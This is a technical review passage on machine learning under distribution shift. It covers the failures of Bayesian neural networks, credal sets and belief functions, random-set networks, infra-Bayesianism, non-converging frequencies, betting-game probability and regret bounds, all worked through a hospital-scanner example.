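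In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tried to explain this. They trained small networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested them on corrupted images and on similar images from other collections. They compared HMC with the single most probable setting of the weights (the MAP solution) and with an ensemble of ten separately trained MAP networks. On foggy or brightened digits, one of the Bayesian networks did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the Bayesian versions were almost 20 points less accurate than either the MAP solution or the ensemble. The Bayesian networks were most competitive on digits that had only been rotated, shifted or stretched.

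The corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every MNIST training image. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weights on the corner pixels have no effect on its output for these images. The training data therefore contain no information about the corner weights. If these are independent of the other weights under the prior, their posterior is the same as their prior, and every network in the Bayesian average has corner weights drawn at random from that prior.

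This does no harm while the corner pixels stay black. Suppose 100 corner pixels feed into one unit, and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1. If noise or a printed label turns all of these pixels white, with a value of 1, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the unit's input. Averaging over many networks does not cancel the effect, because the units respond non-linearly. The MAP solution and an ensemble of MAP networks both ignore the corners, because they set each of these weights to zero, its most probable value under the prior.

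Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that the problem extends to any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, as when several pixels always add up to the same value. For convolutional networks, the same applies to small patches of the image. To check this, they added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The noise reduced the Bayesian network's accuracy but hardly affected the MAP network's. When the noise was along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two networks were about equally robust.

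The failure occurs because corner pixels probably matter under the prior, and the data cannot correct this. It is not misspecification, since the prior includes networks that handle the shifted images well. The MAP network does better because it ignores the corners, which happens to be right for digits. If a second hospital's scanner showed real tissue where the first always showed black, ignoring that region could be a mistake.

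### Repairs and later tests

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that takes account of how the training inputs vary. In each direction, the variance of the first-layer weights is

α × (variance of the training inputs in that direction) + ε

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a tiny constant. Weights for pixels that never change then stay close to zero. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles in many of the tests, but they still did worse than the MAP network on photographs with altered contrast. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) later found the same weakness on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. HMC generally did worst, and a faster sampler with similar predictions did well under mild corruption but fell to last place as the corruption grew.

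In a standard Bayesian neural network, a new input without a label does not change the posterior over the weights. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make the prior depend on the new input, so that uncertainty can grow when a feature that was constant in training starts to vary. To train the method without data from a new environment, they draw many small samples from the training set, some of which will differ markedly from the whole by chance. In six image tests, a type of image that made up 10% of the training set made up 90% of the test set, and their method was more accurate than three others each time. However, every type of image in these tests had also appeared in training, and resampling cannot produce a type that is missing from the training set, such as a scan from a scanner the first hospital never owned.

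In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested nine approximate Bayesian methods on naturally occurring shifts. They trained networks to recognise sleep stages in recordings from ordinary mice, then tested them on five other groups, including narcoleptic mice, mice from other laboratories and rats. The scores below are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each sleep stage and averages over the stages.

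| Method | First network, no shift | First network, shifted | Second network, no shift | Second network, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single MAP network | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| Ensemble of ten MAP networks | 91.7 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| Ensemble with added variation around each network (MultiSWAG) | 91.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 | 78.9 |

Averaging helped more under shift than without it, but even the best scores fell by more than nine points. The gains depended on the network, and with the first network, one of the nine methods scored slightly below the single MAP network on shifted data. None of the nine used full HMC sampling, and the strongest were averages of separately trained networks. According to Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues' explanation, such averages should avoid the problem with unconstrained weights. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*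 (2025) likewise found that the same Bayesian network can perform very differently depending on how one approximates its posterior. Good results from an approximate method are therefore weak evidence that its prior covers the shift.

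## The view that a set of probabilities should replace the single one

A Bayesian at the hospital has to assign a single probability to the next site using many portable scanners, even with no evidence about that site. Supporters of imprecise probability would let the staff give a range instead. They think the hospital should work with a set of distributions, without assigning probabilities to the distributions in it, and that the size of the set should express how much the staff do not know.

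### The case for a set

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, who call their programme Epistemic AI, illustrate the earlier objection about the two coins with a pack of cards. Someone who knows nothing about a pack may still put the chance of drawing the ace of spades at 1/52, the same as for a standard pack. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) repeats a related objection to uniform priors by the statistician Peter Walley. He argued that spreading probability evenly is a precise judgement that the possibilities are equally probable, and that someone who is ignorant has no grounds for it.

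Evidence can also support a group of outcomes without favouring any one of them. A radiologist's note might read "growth present, type unclear", which supports "benign or tumour" as a whole. A single distribution has to divide that support between the two diagnoses.

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues see the same problem in neural networks that give confident wrong answers on shifted or adversarial images. An ordinary classifier outputs a single probability distribution over the classes for each input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Classical learning theory likewise assumes that training and future data come from a single distribution. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, proposes assuming only that the training and future distributions belong to the same set.

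The overconfidence of neural networks is weak evidence that a set of probabilities should replace the single one. A network could respond to an unfamiliar scan by spreading its probability evenly over the classes, which would still be a single distribution. Training does not produce this behaviour, but the fault may lie in the training rather than in the use of a single distribution.

Walley also argued that a prior over distributions does not help, because it averages out to a single distribution. Singh and colleagues conclude that assuming such a prior is equivalent to making the i.i.d. assumption, but this goes too far. In the earlier example, which put a prior on two possible shares of portable scans, seeing one portable scan changed the expected error rate, which could not happen if the scans were independent. Before the first scan arrives, though, the prior does give only one expected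 error rate.

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues want to generalise Bayesian methods rather than abandon them. They treat a single distribution as the special case of a set with one member.

### Credal sets and their bounds

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means any mixture of two members is also a member, and "closed" means the set includes its boundary. Suppose the staff know only that portable scans will make up between 1% and 30% of the total, and that scans of each type will look the same as before. Each possible share gives one distribution, and together these distributions form a credal set. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are its smallest and largest probabilities under any distribution in the set.

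| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| The scan is portable | 1% | 30% |
| The scan is not portable | 70% | 99% |
| The classifier errs | 0.5% | 15% |

The upper probabilities of "portable" and "not portable" add up to 1.29, and the lower ones to 0.71. Every member of the set satisfies Kolmogorov's addition rule. The sums differ from 1 because the two upper probabilities come from different members, as do the two lower ones.

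Walley interpreted these numbers as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays 1 dollar if the next scan is portable. Someone with this credal set would buy the ticket for up to 1 cent and sell it for 30 cents or more, but would decline to trade at prices in between. Someone with a precise probability would have one price for both buying and selling. Lower probabilities are coherent, in Walley's sense, if no combination of bets based on them is certain to lose money.

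The staff can learn from data by applying Bayes' rule to every member of a set of priors. Suppose the share of portable scans is either 1% or 30%, and the staff put the probability of 30% somewhere between 10% and 90%. The expected error rate is between 2.0% and 13.6%. After they observe one portable scan, the probability of the 30% share rises to between 77% and 99.6%, and the expected error rate rises to between 11.7% and 14.9%.

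If the staff had instead represented complete ignorance by allowing any prior probability from 0% to 100%, no amount of data would narrow the range, because Bayes' rule cannot change a prior of exactly 0% or 100%. The staff therefore have to exclude some priors before they see any data, and choosing which to exclude raises some of the same difficulties as choosing a single prior.

### Belief functions and random sets

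*Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) describes a die with faces 1 and 2 covered. When a covered face comes up, an observer knows only that the result is 1 or 2. The observation is a random set, meaning that its value is a set of outcomes instead of a single outcome. If the die is fair, the observation is {1, 2} with probability 1/3 and each of the other four numbers with probability 1/6.

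The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory of evidence from this idea. It assigns weights, or masses, to sets of outcomes. The masses are never negative and add up to 1. The belief in an event is the total mass of the sets that lie entirely inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. Suppose a scan may show healthy tissue, a benign growth or a tumour, and the evidence gives these masses:

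- 0.5 to "benign"
- 0.1 to "healthy"
- 0.4 to "benign or tumour"

| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tumour | 0 | 0.4 |
| Benign or tumour | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tumour or healthy | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Belief and plausibility are the lower and upper probabilities of a credal set. Here the set contains every distribution that gives "healthy" exactly 10%, "tumour" between 0 and 40%, and "benign" the rest. The portable scanners can be described in the same way, with mass 0.01 on "portable", 0.70 on "not portable" and 0.29 on "either".

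To make a decision, one can convert the masses into a single distribution by dividing the mass of each set equally among its members. This gives 70% for "benign", 20% for "tumour" and 10% for "healthy". This distribution is called the pignistic probability, from the Latin word for a wager, and it lies at the centre of mass of the credal set. However, the conversion splits the unclear portion evenly between "benign" and "tumour", which is the kind of split Walley objected to. Supporters accept this for the final choice because they keep the masses separately, as a record of what they do not know.

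### Credal learning theory

*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single distribution in the classical guarantee with a set of distributions, called a credal set. The learner has several training sets, each with its own distribution, as when the data come from different hospitals. It constructs the credal set from these and assumes that the next distribution it meets, such as a new hospital's, belongs to the set.

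They suggest several ways to construct the set. One method fits a distribution to each training set, allows a fraction ε of future data to come from any source, and includes all mixtures of the resulting distributions. If the shares of portable scans at the known hospitals run from 1% to 30%, an ε of 5% widens the range to 0.95%–33.5%. Another method caps the probability of each outcome. In their example with three outcomes, the highest probabilities estimated from any of four training sets are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing these by the largest gives caps of 0.5, 1 and 0.75, and the credal set contains every distribution within the caps.

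A third method sets each outcome's lower probability to its lowest nonzero frequency in any data set, so that outcomes missing from one data set still count. In the paper's example, one data set consists of three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the other of six 5s and two 6s. The lower probabilities are 1/3 for a 4, 1/3 for a 5 and 1/4 for a 6. Since a 4 and a 6 together have a probability of at least 7/12, a 5 can have at most 5/12, although 5s make up three quarters of the second data set. The credal set therefore excludes the second data set's observed frequencies.

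For the bound itself, suppose that some model on a finite list is perfect at the new hospital, and that the learner runs ERM on n labelled scans from there. Call a model bad if its risk exceeds ε. A bad model classifies all n scans correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than exp(−εn). ERM always finds a model with no training errors, so it can pick a bad model only if at least one bad model makes no mistakes on these scans. The classical proof applies the union bound to all M models. Caprio and colleagues count only the B models that are bad under at least one distribution in the credal set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the chosen model is then at most

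ε = ( ln B + ln(1/δ) ) / n

Checking the extreme members of the set is enough to find these B models. Here the extremes are the distributions with 1% and 30% portable scans, and a model's risk under any mixture of the two lies between its risks under each.

Replacing B with M gives the classical bound, which holds for every distribution and needs no credal set. With 1,000 models, 10,000 scans and 95% confidence, the classical bound is 0.10%. If the credal set implies that only 100 of the models can be bad, the bound falls to 0.08%. The gain is small because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Caprio and colleagues also extend the theory to infinite classes of models, where their result reduces to the classical theorem if the credal set has a single member.

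This guarantee covers a model trained on labelled scans from the new hospital, the case classical theory already handles. For a model trained under one member of the set and used under another, Caprio and colleagues add the set's diameter, the largest total-variation distance between any two members. In the hospital example, this adds 29 points. The result is essentially the earlier total-variation bound.

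If the data's distribution changes exactly halfway through, the sum of the risks before and after the change is at most four times the original bound. But the method trains a separate model on each half, so it requires knowing when the change happened.

Cuzzolin presents a sketch of an argument for the harder task of training under one member of the set and bounding the risk under the worst member. He first assumes that some model is perfect under at least one member. If the training data come from a different member, even the best model may make training errors, and the proof fails where it relies on ERM finding a model with no training errors. He then suggests assuming that every member has its own perfect model. This repairs that step but does not complete the proof, because a model can be perfect under the training distribution and bad under another, such as one that includes a new make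 of scanner.

### Whether the true distribution lies in the set

All of these guarantees assume that the credal set contains the new hospital's distribution. Caprio and colleagues point out that ordinary statistical methods often rely on the stronger assumption that one family of distributions describes the data exactly. They consider their assumption natural when the data sets come from similar tasks, and suggest enlarging the credal set as new data arrive. They also list the assumption as a limitation, and leave it to future work to guarantee that the set contains the true distribution.

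The new hospital can check part of the assumption without any diagnoses by counting its portable scans. A share of 40% would show that the set was too small. Checking for a different definition of a tumour requires diagnosed scans, and with those the staff could measure the classifier's error rate directly. The credal set is most useful before any diagnoses arrive, when the staff cannot test its assumptions about the labels.

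Adding more hospitals to the training data does not help with a new type of scanner if none of them uses it, because no mixture of their distributions includes its scans. Allowing a fraction of the data to come from an unknown distribution covers the new scanner only if it produces no more than that fraction of the scans.

### How a random-set neural network works

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues bring belief functions into image classification. An ordinary network has one output for each class. A random-set network has one output for each of a number of sets of classes, and each output is the network's belief that the true class is in that set. Building and training one takes four steps:

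1. Choose the sets. With 100 classes there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, so the method keeps only those whose classes look most alike. It uses an existing network to turn each training image into a list of features, compresses these to three dimensions, and draws an ellipsoid around most of the points in each class. It then keeps the sets of classes whose ellipsoids overlap most. For a task with 100 classes, the researchers kept 200 such sets plus the 100 single classes.
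2. Set the targets. If a training scan shows a tumour, the target is 1 for every set that contains "tumour" and 0 for every other set.
3. Train the network to match the targets. The loss function penalises errors in each belief value separately. It also adds a penalty if the masses implied by these beliefs are negative or add up to more than 1.
4. Correct any remaining violations. After training, the method changes negative masses to zero and gives any unassigned mass to the set of all classes.

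To read a prediction, the user first recovers the masses from the beliefs. For example, the mass on "benign or tumour" is the belief in that set minus the beliefs in "benign" and "tumour" separately. The user then calculates the pignistic probabilities and picks the most probable class. The credal width, which is the gap between that class's lower and upper probabilities, measures epistemic uncertainty. For the masses in the earlier example, the predicted class is "benign", with a pignistic probability of 70% and a range from 50% to 90%, so the credal width is 40 percentage points. Another scan might have masses of 0.7 on "benign", 0.2 on "tumour" and 0.1 on "healthy". It would have the same pignistic probabilities but a credal width of zero.

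Each training target treats the true class as certain, so the network does not learn from the targets when to express ignorance. If 70% of scans with the same appearance are benign, 20% show a tumour and 10% are healthy, the belief values that minimise the expected loss are 0.7 for "benign", 0.2 for "tumour" and 0.9 for "benign or tumour". These add up like ordinary probabilities and leave no mass on the set "benign or tumour". A positive credal width therefore appears only where the network fails to minimise the expected loss. That may well happen on unfamiliar scans, but the loss function does not guarantee it, so only tests on shifted data can show whether the width is a useful warning.

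*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a small number of well-chosen sets of classes often works better than all possible sets, because a large number makes learning harder. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies the method to data whose items are linked, such as pages in a network, and by default uses every non-empty set of classes. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that most Epistemic AI methods offer no statistical guarantee on their own, and that researchers have not yet agreed on how to compare these methods' predictions with those of other methods.

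### Leaving the degree of caution to the user

Singh and colleagues apply credal sets to the choice between models. They describe an engineer who trains a model on data from hospitals across Europe, for doctors who may use it elsewhere. The engineer doesn't know how cautious the doctors will want to be. A credal set often leaves the choice open, because one model ranks above another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set. Of the two classifiers compared earlier, the one from the running example is better if portable scans make up less than 2% of the total, and the other, which errs on 1% of all scans, is better if they make up more. Neither ranks above the other under the credal set, where the share of portable scans runs from 1% to 30%.

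Singh and colleagues let the user decide by setting a number λ between 0 and 1. At 0, the model should have the lowest average risk over the training hospitals, and at 1 it should have the lowest risk at the worst hospital. For values in between, it should have the lowest average risk over the fraction 1 − λ of hospitals where its risk is highest. Suppose there are 40 hospitals, and portable scans make up 1% of scans at 39 of them and 30% at the other.

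| λ | Hospitals in the average | Running classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 40 | 0.9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | Worst 20 | 1.2% | 1% |
| 0.9 | Worst 4 | 4.1% | 1% |
| 1 | Worst 1 | 15% | 1% |

A user who sets λ below about 0.28 would choose the running classifier, and a more cautious user would choose the second.

The engineer trains one model that takes both the scan and λ as inputs, rather than a separate model for each λ. The simplest method, minimising the average risk over many values of λ, would require the engineer to decide how much weight to give each value, which again means guessing what users want. Singh and colleagues' algorithm instead chooses new weights at every training step. For each λ in a sample, it calculates the direction in which to adjust the model so that the risk at that λ falls fastest. It then finds the shortest weighted average of these directions.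 If this average is not zero, a small enough step along it lowers the risk at every sampled λ.

They also prove, under some conditions, a bound on how far the model's risk at the user's chosen λ can exceed the lowest possible risk. The bound shrinks as the number of scans per hospital and the number of sampled λ values grow. It applies to averages over the training hospitals, so even a user who chooses λ = 1 has no guarantee for a hospital where the model does worse than at any of them. The user also has to know how much caution is appropriate, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult to determine.

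### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism applies sets of probabilities to agents that act and learn from the results. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (Diffractor) presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in 2020. It starts from the problem of misspecification (or non-realizability), where the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy described the theory as a way to analyse learning algorithms in this situation. An agent's prior cannot include a complete description of the world, because the agent is part of that world, which may also contain other systems at least as complex as the agent.

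An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of environments, so it can leave parts of the world undescribed. One such hypothesis is the set of all environments in which portable scans make up between 5% and 15% of the total, whatever else happens. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives the example of a hypothesis that specifies a recommended action for each situation and a minimum for its expected value, but makes no prediction about the other actions. Such a hypothesis can be true of a world too complex for the agent to describe in full.

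The agent can still assign probabilities to hypotheses when it has grounds for them. When it has none, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, it assumes the worst case. It compares policies, or plans of action, by their lowest expected reward across the set of probability distributions, and chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest.

Choosing by the worst case creates a difficulty when new information arrives. Suppose the hospital faces two possible environments, A and B. In both, the first scan has a 50% chance of being portable. If it is not portable, the hospital gains 0 in A and 10 in B, whatever it does. If it is portable, the hospital must choose between option X, which gains 6 in A and 0 in B, and option Y, which gains 2 in both.

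| Planned response to a portable scan | Expected gain in A | Expected gain in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Option Y | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Before the scan arrives, the hospital should plan to choose X. But if a portable scan arrives and the hospital considers only the gains still available, X has a worst case of 0 and Y has a worst case of 2, so it would abandon its plan. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by adding an offset to each environment. The offset records the expected gain from the possibilities that the observation has ruled out, which here is 0 in A and 5 in B. With the offsets included, the comparison is the same as in the table, and the hospital keeps to its plan. In symbols, each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor c and an offset b, and gives a reward f the value

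c × E_μ[f] + b

Credal sets have no offsets and are therefore a special case. If the set has only one member, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. In one experiment, the agent chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which gives a reward more often than the other. In "risky" worlds, the option that usually gives more reward also carries a small chance of a catastrophic loss. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median total shortfall, compared with an agent that knew the true world, was 9.6. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior had the same shortfall, while one that gave risky worlds a probability of 1% had a shortfall of 610.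 When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a shortfall of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

In another experiment, the first option pays off with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. These probabilities can change at every step, possibly under an adversary's control. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second option because its worst case is better. It does so even if the first option keeps paying more, since an adversary could lower the first option's probability once the agent switches. The Bayesian agents here are each certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second option, so the experiment does not show that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

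The theory also covers environments that respond to the agent's policy, such as an attacker who studies a classifier. Aryal and colleagues test this with Newcomb's problem, in which an open box contains 1 dollar and a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take the closed box alone. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α dollars on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10α. Taking only the closed box is better when α exceeds 55%, and the infra-Bayesian agent chose the better option above and below this threshold. However, it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to learn them.

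So far the agent handles only small problems with a few hypotheses and no lasting effects from one decision to the next. Its guarantee allows the total shortfall to grow in proportion to the number of decisions, so the agent need not improve with experience. The guarantee also requires at least one hypothesis to be true, although partial hypotheses are easier to satisfy than complete ones. A hospital that considers only shares between 1% and 30% has no guarantee if the true share is 40%.

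## The view that data need not follow any stable distribution

A credal set usually assumes that the second hospital's scans follow some distribution, but leaves open which one. Some researchers drop this assumption too. The share of portable scans might never converge, and Kolmogorov doubted that every random phenomenon has a definite probability. Some of these researchers keep the idea that probabilities are frequencies and work out what remains when the frequencies don't converge. Others treat prediction as a game against an opponent who may choose any outcome, and look for guarantees that hold whatever the opponent does.

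### Collectives and Ville's objection

The frequency school goes back to Richard von Mises, who in 1919 based probability on infinite sequences that he called collectives. Write 1 for a portable scan and 0 for any other. The resulting sequence is a collective if it meets two conditions:

- The share of ones converges to a limit. Von Mises defined the probability of a portable scan as this limit.
- The share of ones converges to the same limit in every subsequence that a "selection rule" picks out. A rule such as "take each scan that follows two portable ones" has to decide whether to include a scan before seeing its type.

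The second condition is meant to capture randomness, because it implies that a gambler gains nothing by choosing when to bet. It can't hold for every rule, since one of them picks out exactly the 1s in the sequence. According to *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman, 2022), Abraham Wald proved in 1939 that suitable sequences exist for any countable list of rules. A year later Alonzo Church proposed allowing only the rules that an algorithm can carry out.

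The French mathematician Jean Ville objected that these two conditions are not enough. In some sequences that satisfy both, the share of ones approaches its limit only from below, whereas in tosses of a fair coin the share of heads keeps crossing one half. Ville argued that a random sequence should obey the other laws of probability too, not just the convergence of frequencies. He proposed letting the gambler vary the stakes as well as the timing of the bets, an idea that later became the basis of the game-theoretic school.

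### A frequency that never settles

Von Mises's first condition, that relative frequencies converge to a limit, can also fail. Suppose a hospital takes one ordinary scan, then two portable ones, then four ordinary, then eight portable, and so on, doubling the block length each time. By the end of a portable block of length L, the hospital has taken about 2L scans, of which about L + L/4 + L/16 + … = 4L/3, or two thirds, are portable. The next block adds 2L ordinary scans, which doubles the total and cuts the portable share to one third. The share keeps moving between these two values, so it has no limit.

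| Scans so far | Current block | Share of portable scans so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1,023 | Portable, just finished | 66.7% |
| 2,047 | Ordinary, just finished | 33.3% |
| 4,095 | Portable, just finished | 66.7% |
| 8,191 | Ordinary, just finished | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | Portable, unfinished | 45.4% |
| 16,383 | Portable, just finished | 66.7% |

The share swings between one third and two thirds forever. After n scans, one more scan can change the share by at most 1/n, so it also passes close to every value in between. Every number from one third to two thirds is therefore a limit point, meaning that the share comes arbitrarily close to it again and again.

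This sequence has no limiting frequency, but it is easy to predict. A forecaster who always expects the next scan to be the same type as the last is wrong only when a block begins, which happens 13 times in the first 10,000 scans after the opening one. Learning can therefore succeed even when frequencies are unstable.

### From limit points to sets of probabilities

In *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) use the limit points in place of the missing limit. They define the upper expectation of each loss function as the largest limit point of its running average, and prove that this upper expectation satisfies Walley's conditions for coherent betting prices for any sequence. In the block sequence, a portable scan has a lower probability of one third and an upper probability of two thirds. If the classifier errs on every second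 portable scan, its average loss swings between 16.7% and 33.3%, so its upper expected loss is 33.3%.

This approach also allows updating on evidence. To find the probability of a tumour given a portable scan, one counts tumours among the portable scans only and takes the limit points of that share. Fröhlich and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as applying Bayes' rule to every member of the set, as long as the lower probability of a portable scan is above zero. Credal sets, which Walley justified by what a person would be willing to bet, can therefore also describe frequencies in the world.

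Their work builds on Ivanenko and Labkovsky, whose main theorem is about sampling nets, which generalize sequences. A sampling net is a collection of finite samples, ordered so that limits can be defined, but the samples need not be the beginnings of one long list. The limit points of any sampling net form a closed set of probabilities, and every non-empty closed set of probabilities is the set of limit points of some sampling net.

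Fröhlich and colleagues show that ordinary sequences are enough if there are finitely many outcomes. For any coherent upper expectation, they construct a sequence that produces it. In an extended version, *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (2023), they explain that the sequence's frequencies move around the edge of the chosen set of distributions forever. Each new outcome changes the frequencies only slightly, so choosing suitable outcomes can steer them along a curve. The edge is enough because an expected loss always reaches its maximum there.

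Ivanenko and Labkovsky also derive a decision rule, which is to choose the option with the smallest upper expected loss. In the hospital example, the classifier's average loss will keep coming close to 33.3%, but for any margin, however small, there is a point after which the average never exceeds 33.3% by more than that margin. The rule reduces to minimizing ordinary average loss if the set of distributions has one member, and to the "minmax" criterion if the set contains every distribution.

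The frequentist sets differ from Kolmogorov's probabilities in one respect. Limiting frequencies obey the addition rule for two events but do not always satisfy Kolmogorov's Axiom 6. Suppose a hospital numbers its patients 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scans each of them once. For any n, the event "the patient's number is n or higher" has a limiting frequency of 1. But no number belongs to all of these events, so Axiom 6 requires their probabilities to fall to zero as n grows.

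### What an infinite sequence implies about finite data

No finite set of scans determines a limit point. After 10,000 scans from the block sequence, the hospital can safely reject the i.i.d. assumption, since a run of 4,096 ordinary scans would be practically impossible if scans were independent and a third were portable. But it can't tell whether the frequency of portable scans will converge. If 1% of later scans were portable, the overall share would converge to 1% despite the swings so far.

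Fröhlich and colleagues accept this objection but point out that it applies equally to the usual assumption. No finite number of observations can refute the claim that frequencies converge, so it is "a matter of faith". The law of large numbers does not settle the question, because it states only that convergence has probability 1 under a measure that already makes the data i.i.d. They regard convergence as an idealisation of data that look roughly stable, and divergence as an idealisation of data that don't. They cite measurements by Igor Gorban in which frequencies kept fluctuating over very long periods.

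This justifies using the theory as a model but does not give the hospital a bound like Hoeffding's. Fröhlich and colleagues concede that such a bound needs a further assumption about randomness, which could take the form of selection rules, and leave this to later work. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, take a step in this direction by assuming that the outcomes are independent but that each has its own distribution from a given set. The overall frequency may then fail to settle, as in the block sequence, or it may settle even though subsequences have different frequencies. For example, if odd-numbered scans have a 1% chance of being portable and even-numbered ones a 30% chance, the overall share converges to 15.5%, which is wrong for both groups. A selection rule that takes every second scan reveals the difference. For the case where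 the overall frequency does not settle, Fröhlich and Williamson prove a negative result about an earlier method of estimating the set from data, though they argue that it does not warrant pessimism.

### Probability as a betting game

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk developed Ville's idea into a version of probability theory that starts from a game instead of a probability measure. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, a paper first presented in 2005, set out the game for outcomes that are either 0 or 1. In each round:

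1. Reality announces any background information, such as the time of day.
2. Forecaster announces a probability p that the outcome will be 1.
3. Skeptic chooses a stake s, which may be negative.
4. Reality announces the outcome y, and Skeptic's capital changes by s × (y − p).

Skeptic starts with 1 dollar and must never risk going into debt. Reality can choose any outcome, and nobody assumes that the outcomes are random. If Skeptic becomes rich, the forecasts were bad.

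Suppose Forecaster always gives a portable scan a probability of 1%, and Skeptic suspects that 30% is closer. Skeptic can choose stakes that multiply the capital by the importance weights from the section on distribution shift, which are 30 after a portable scan and about 0.71 after any other. If three of the first ten scans are portable, a starting dollar grows to about 2,400 dollars. If the 1% forecasts were correct probabilities, the chance of ever reaching that amount would be at most 1 in 2,400.

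The same limit holds for any betting strategy, so a large capital is always evidence against the forecasts. Conversely, Ville proved that for any event to which the forecasts give a probability below ε, Skeptic has a strategy that turns 1 dollar into more than 1/ε dollars if the event happens. Betting can therefore detect any violation of a law of probability, including the one-sided convergence that selection rules miss.

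Forecaster can also announce an interval, with one price for buying and another for selling. De Cooman and De Bock (2021), in *Randomness is inherently imprecise*, call a sequence random for an interval if no computable strategy makes Skeptic arbitrarily rich at those prices. They prove that some sequences are random for a fixed interval but not for any computable forecasts that are more precise. This suggests that imprecision can be a feature of the data, not only of someone's knowledge.

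But the result depends on the restriction to algorithms. Persiau and colleagues prove that for every interval of more than one point, some changing series of single probabilities has exactly the same random sequences, although no algorithm can compute that series. Even an infinite sequence is therefore not enough to tell whether its outcomes came from a fixed set of probabilities or from one probability that kept changing. The set has a practical advantage because someone can write it down.

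### Regret

If an opponent can choose the data freely, a learner cannot guarantee a low error rate, because the opponent can set the labels by coin toss. The learner can still guarantee low regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 rules for reading scans and learns the true diagnosis after each of 10,000 scans. It gives every rule an initial weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by exp(−η) whenever the rule is wrong, where η is a small positive number. For each scan, it picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it.

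With N rules, the sum of the weights starts at N. If the best rule makes m mistakes in T rounds, the sum ends at exp(−ηm) or more, because that rule alone still has this weight. Let Q be the expected number of mistakes that the hospital makes. The lemma that capped each factor in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality also limits how slowly the weights shrink, so that after T rounds their sum is at most N × exp(−ηQ + Tη²/8). Combining the two limits gives

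Q − m ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The choice η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the right-hand side as small as possible and leaves

Q − m ≤ √( (T/2) · ln N )

For N = 1,000 and T = 10,000, the regret bound is about 186 mistakes, or an average of 1.9 percentage points a round. The i.i.d. guarantee had a margin of 2.3 points for the same numbers, and the two formulas are nearly the same. The regret bound requires no assumption about the data. The only randomness is in the hospital's own choices, and the opponent must not be able to foresee it. If a learner announced its answers in advance, an opponent could make every one wrong, even though one of the fixed answers, "always tumour" or "always healthy", would have been right at least half the time.

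The bound can be smaller for other losses. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that if the learner forecasts probabilities and is scored by squared error, the average regret can be as low as (ln N)/2T, which here is 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why low regret is a weaker promise than low error

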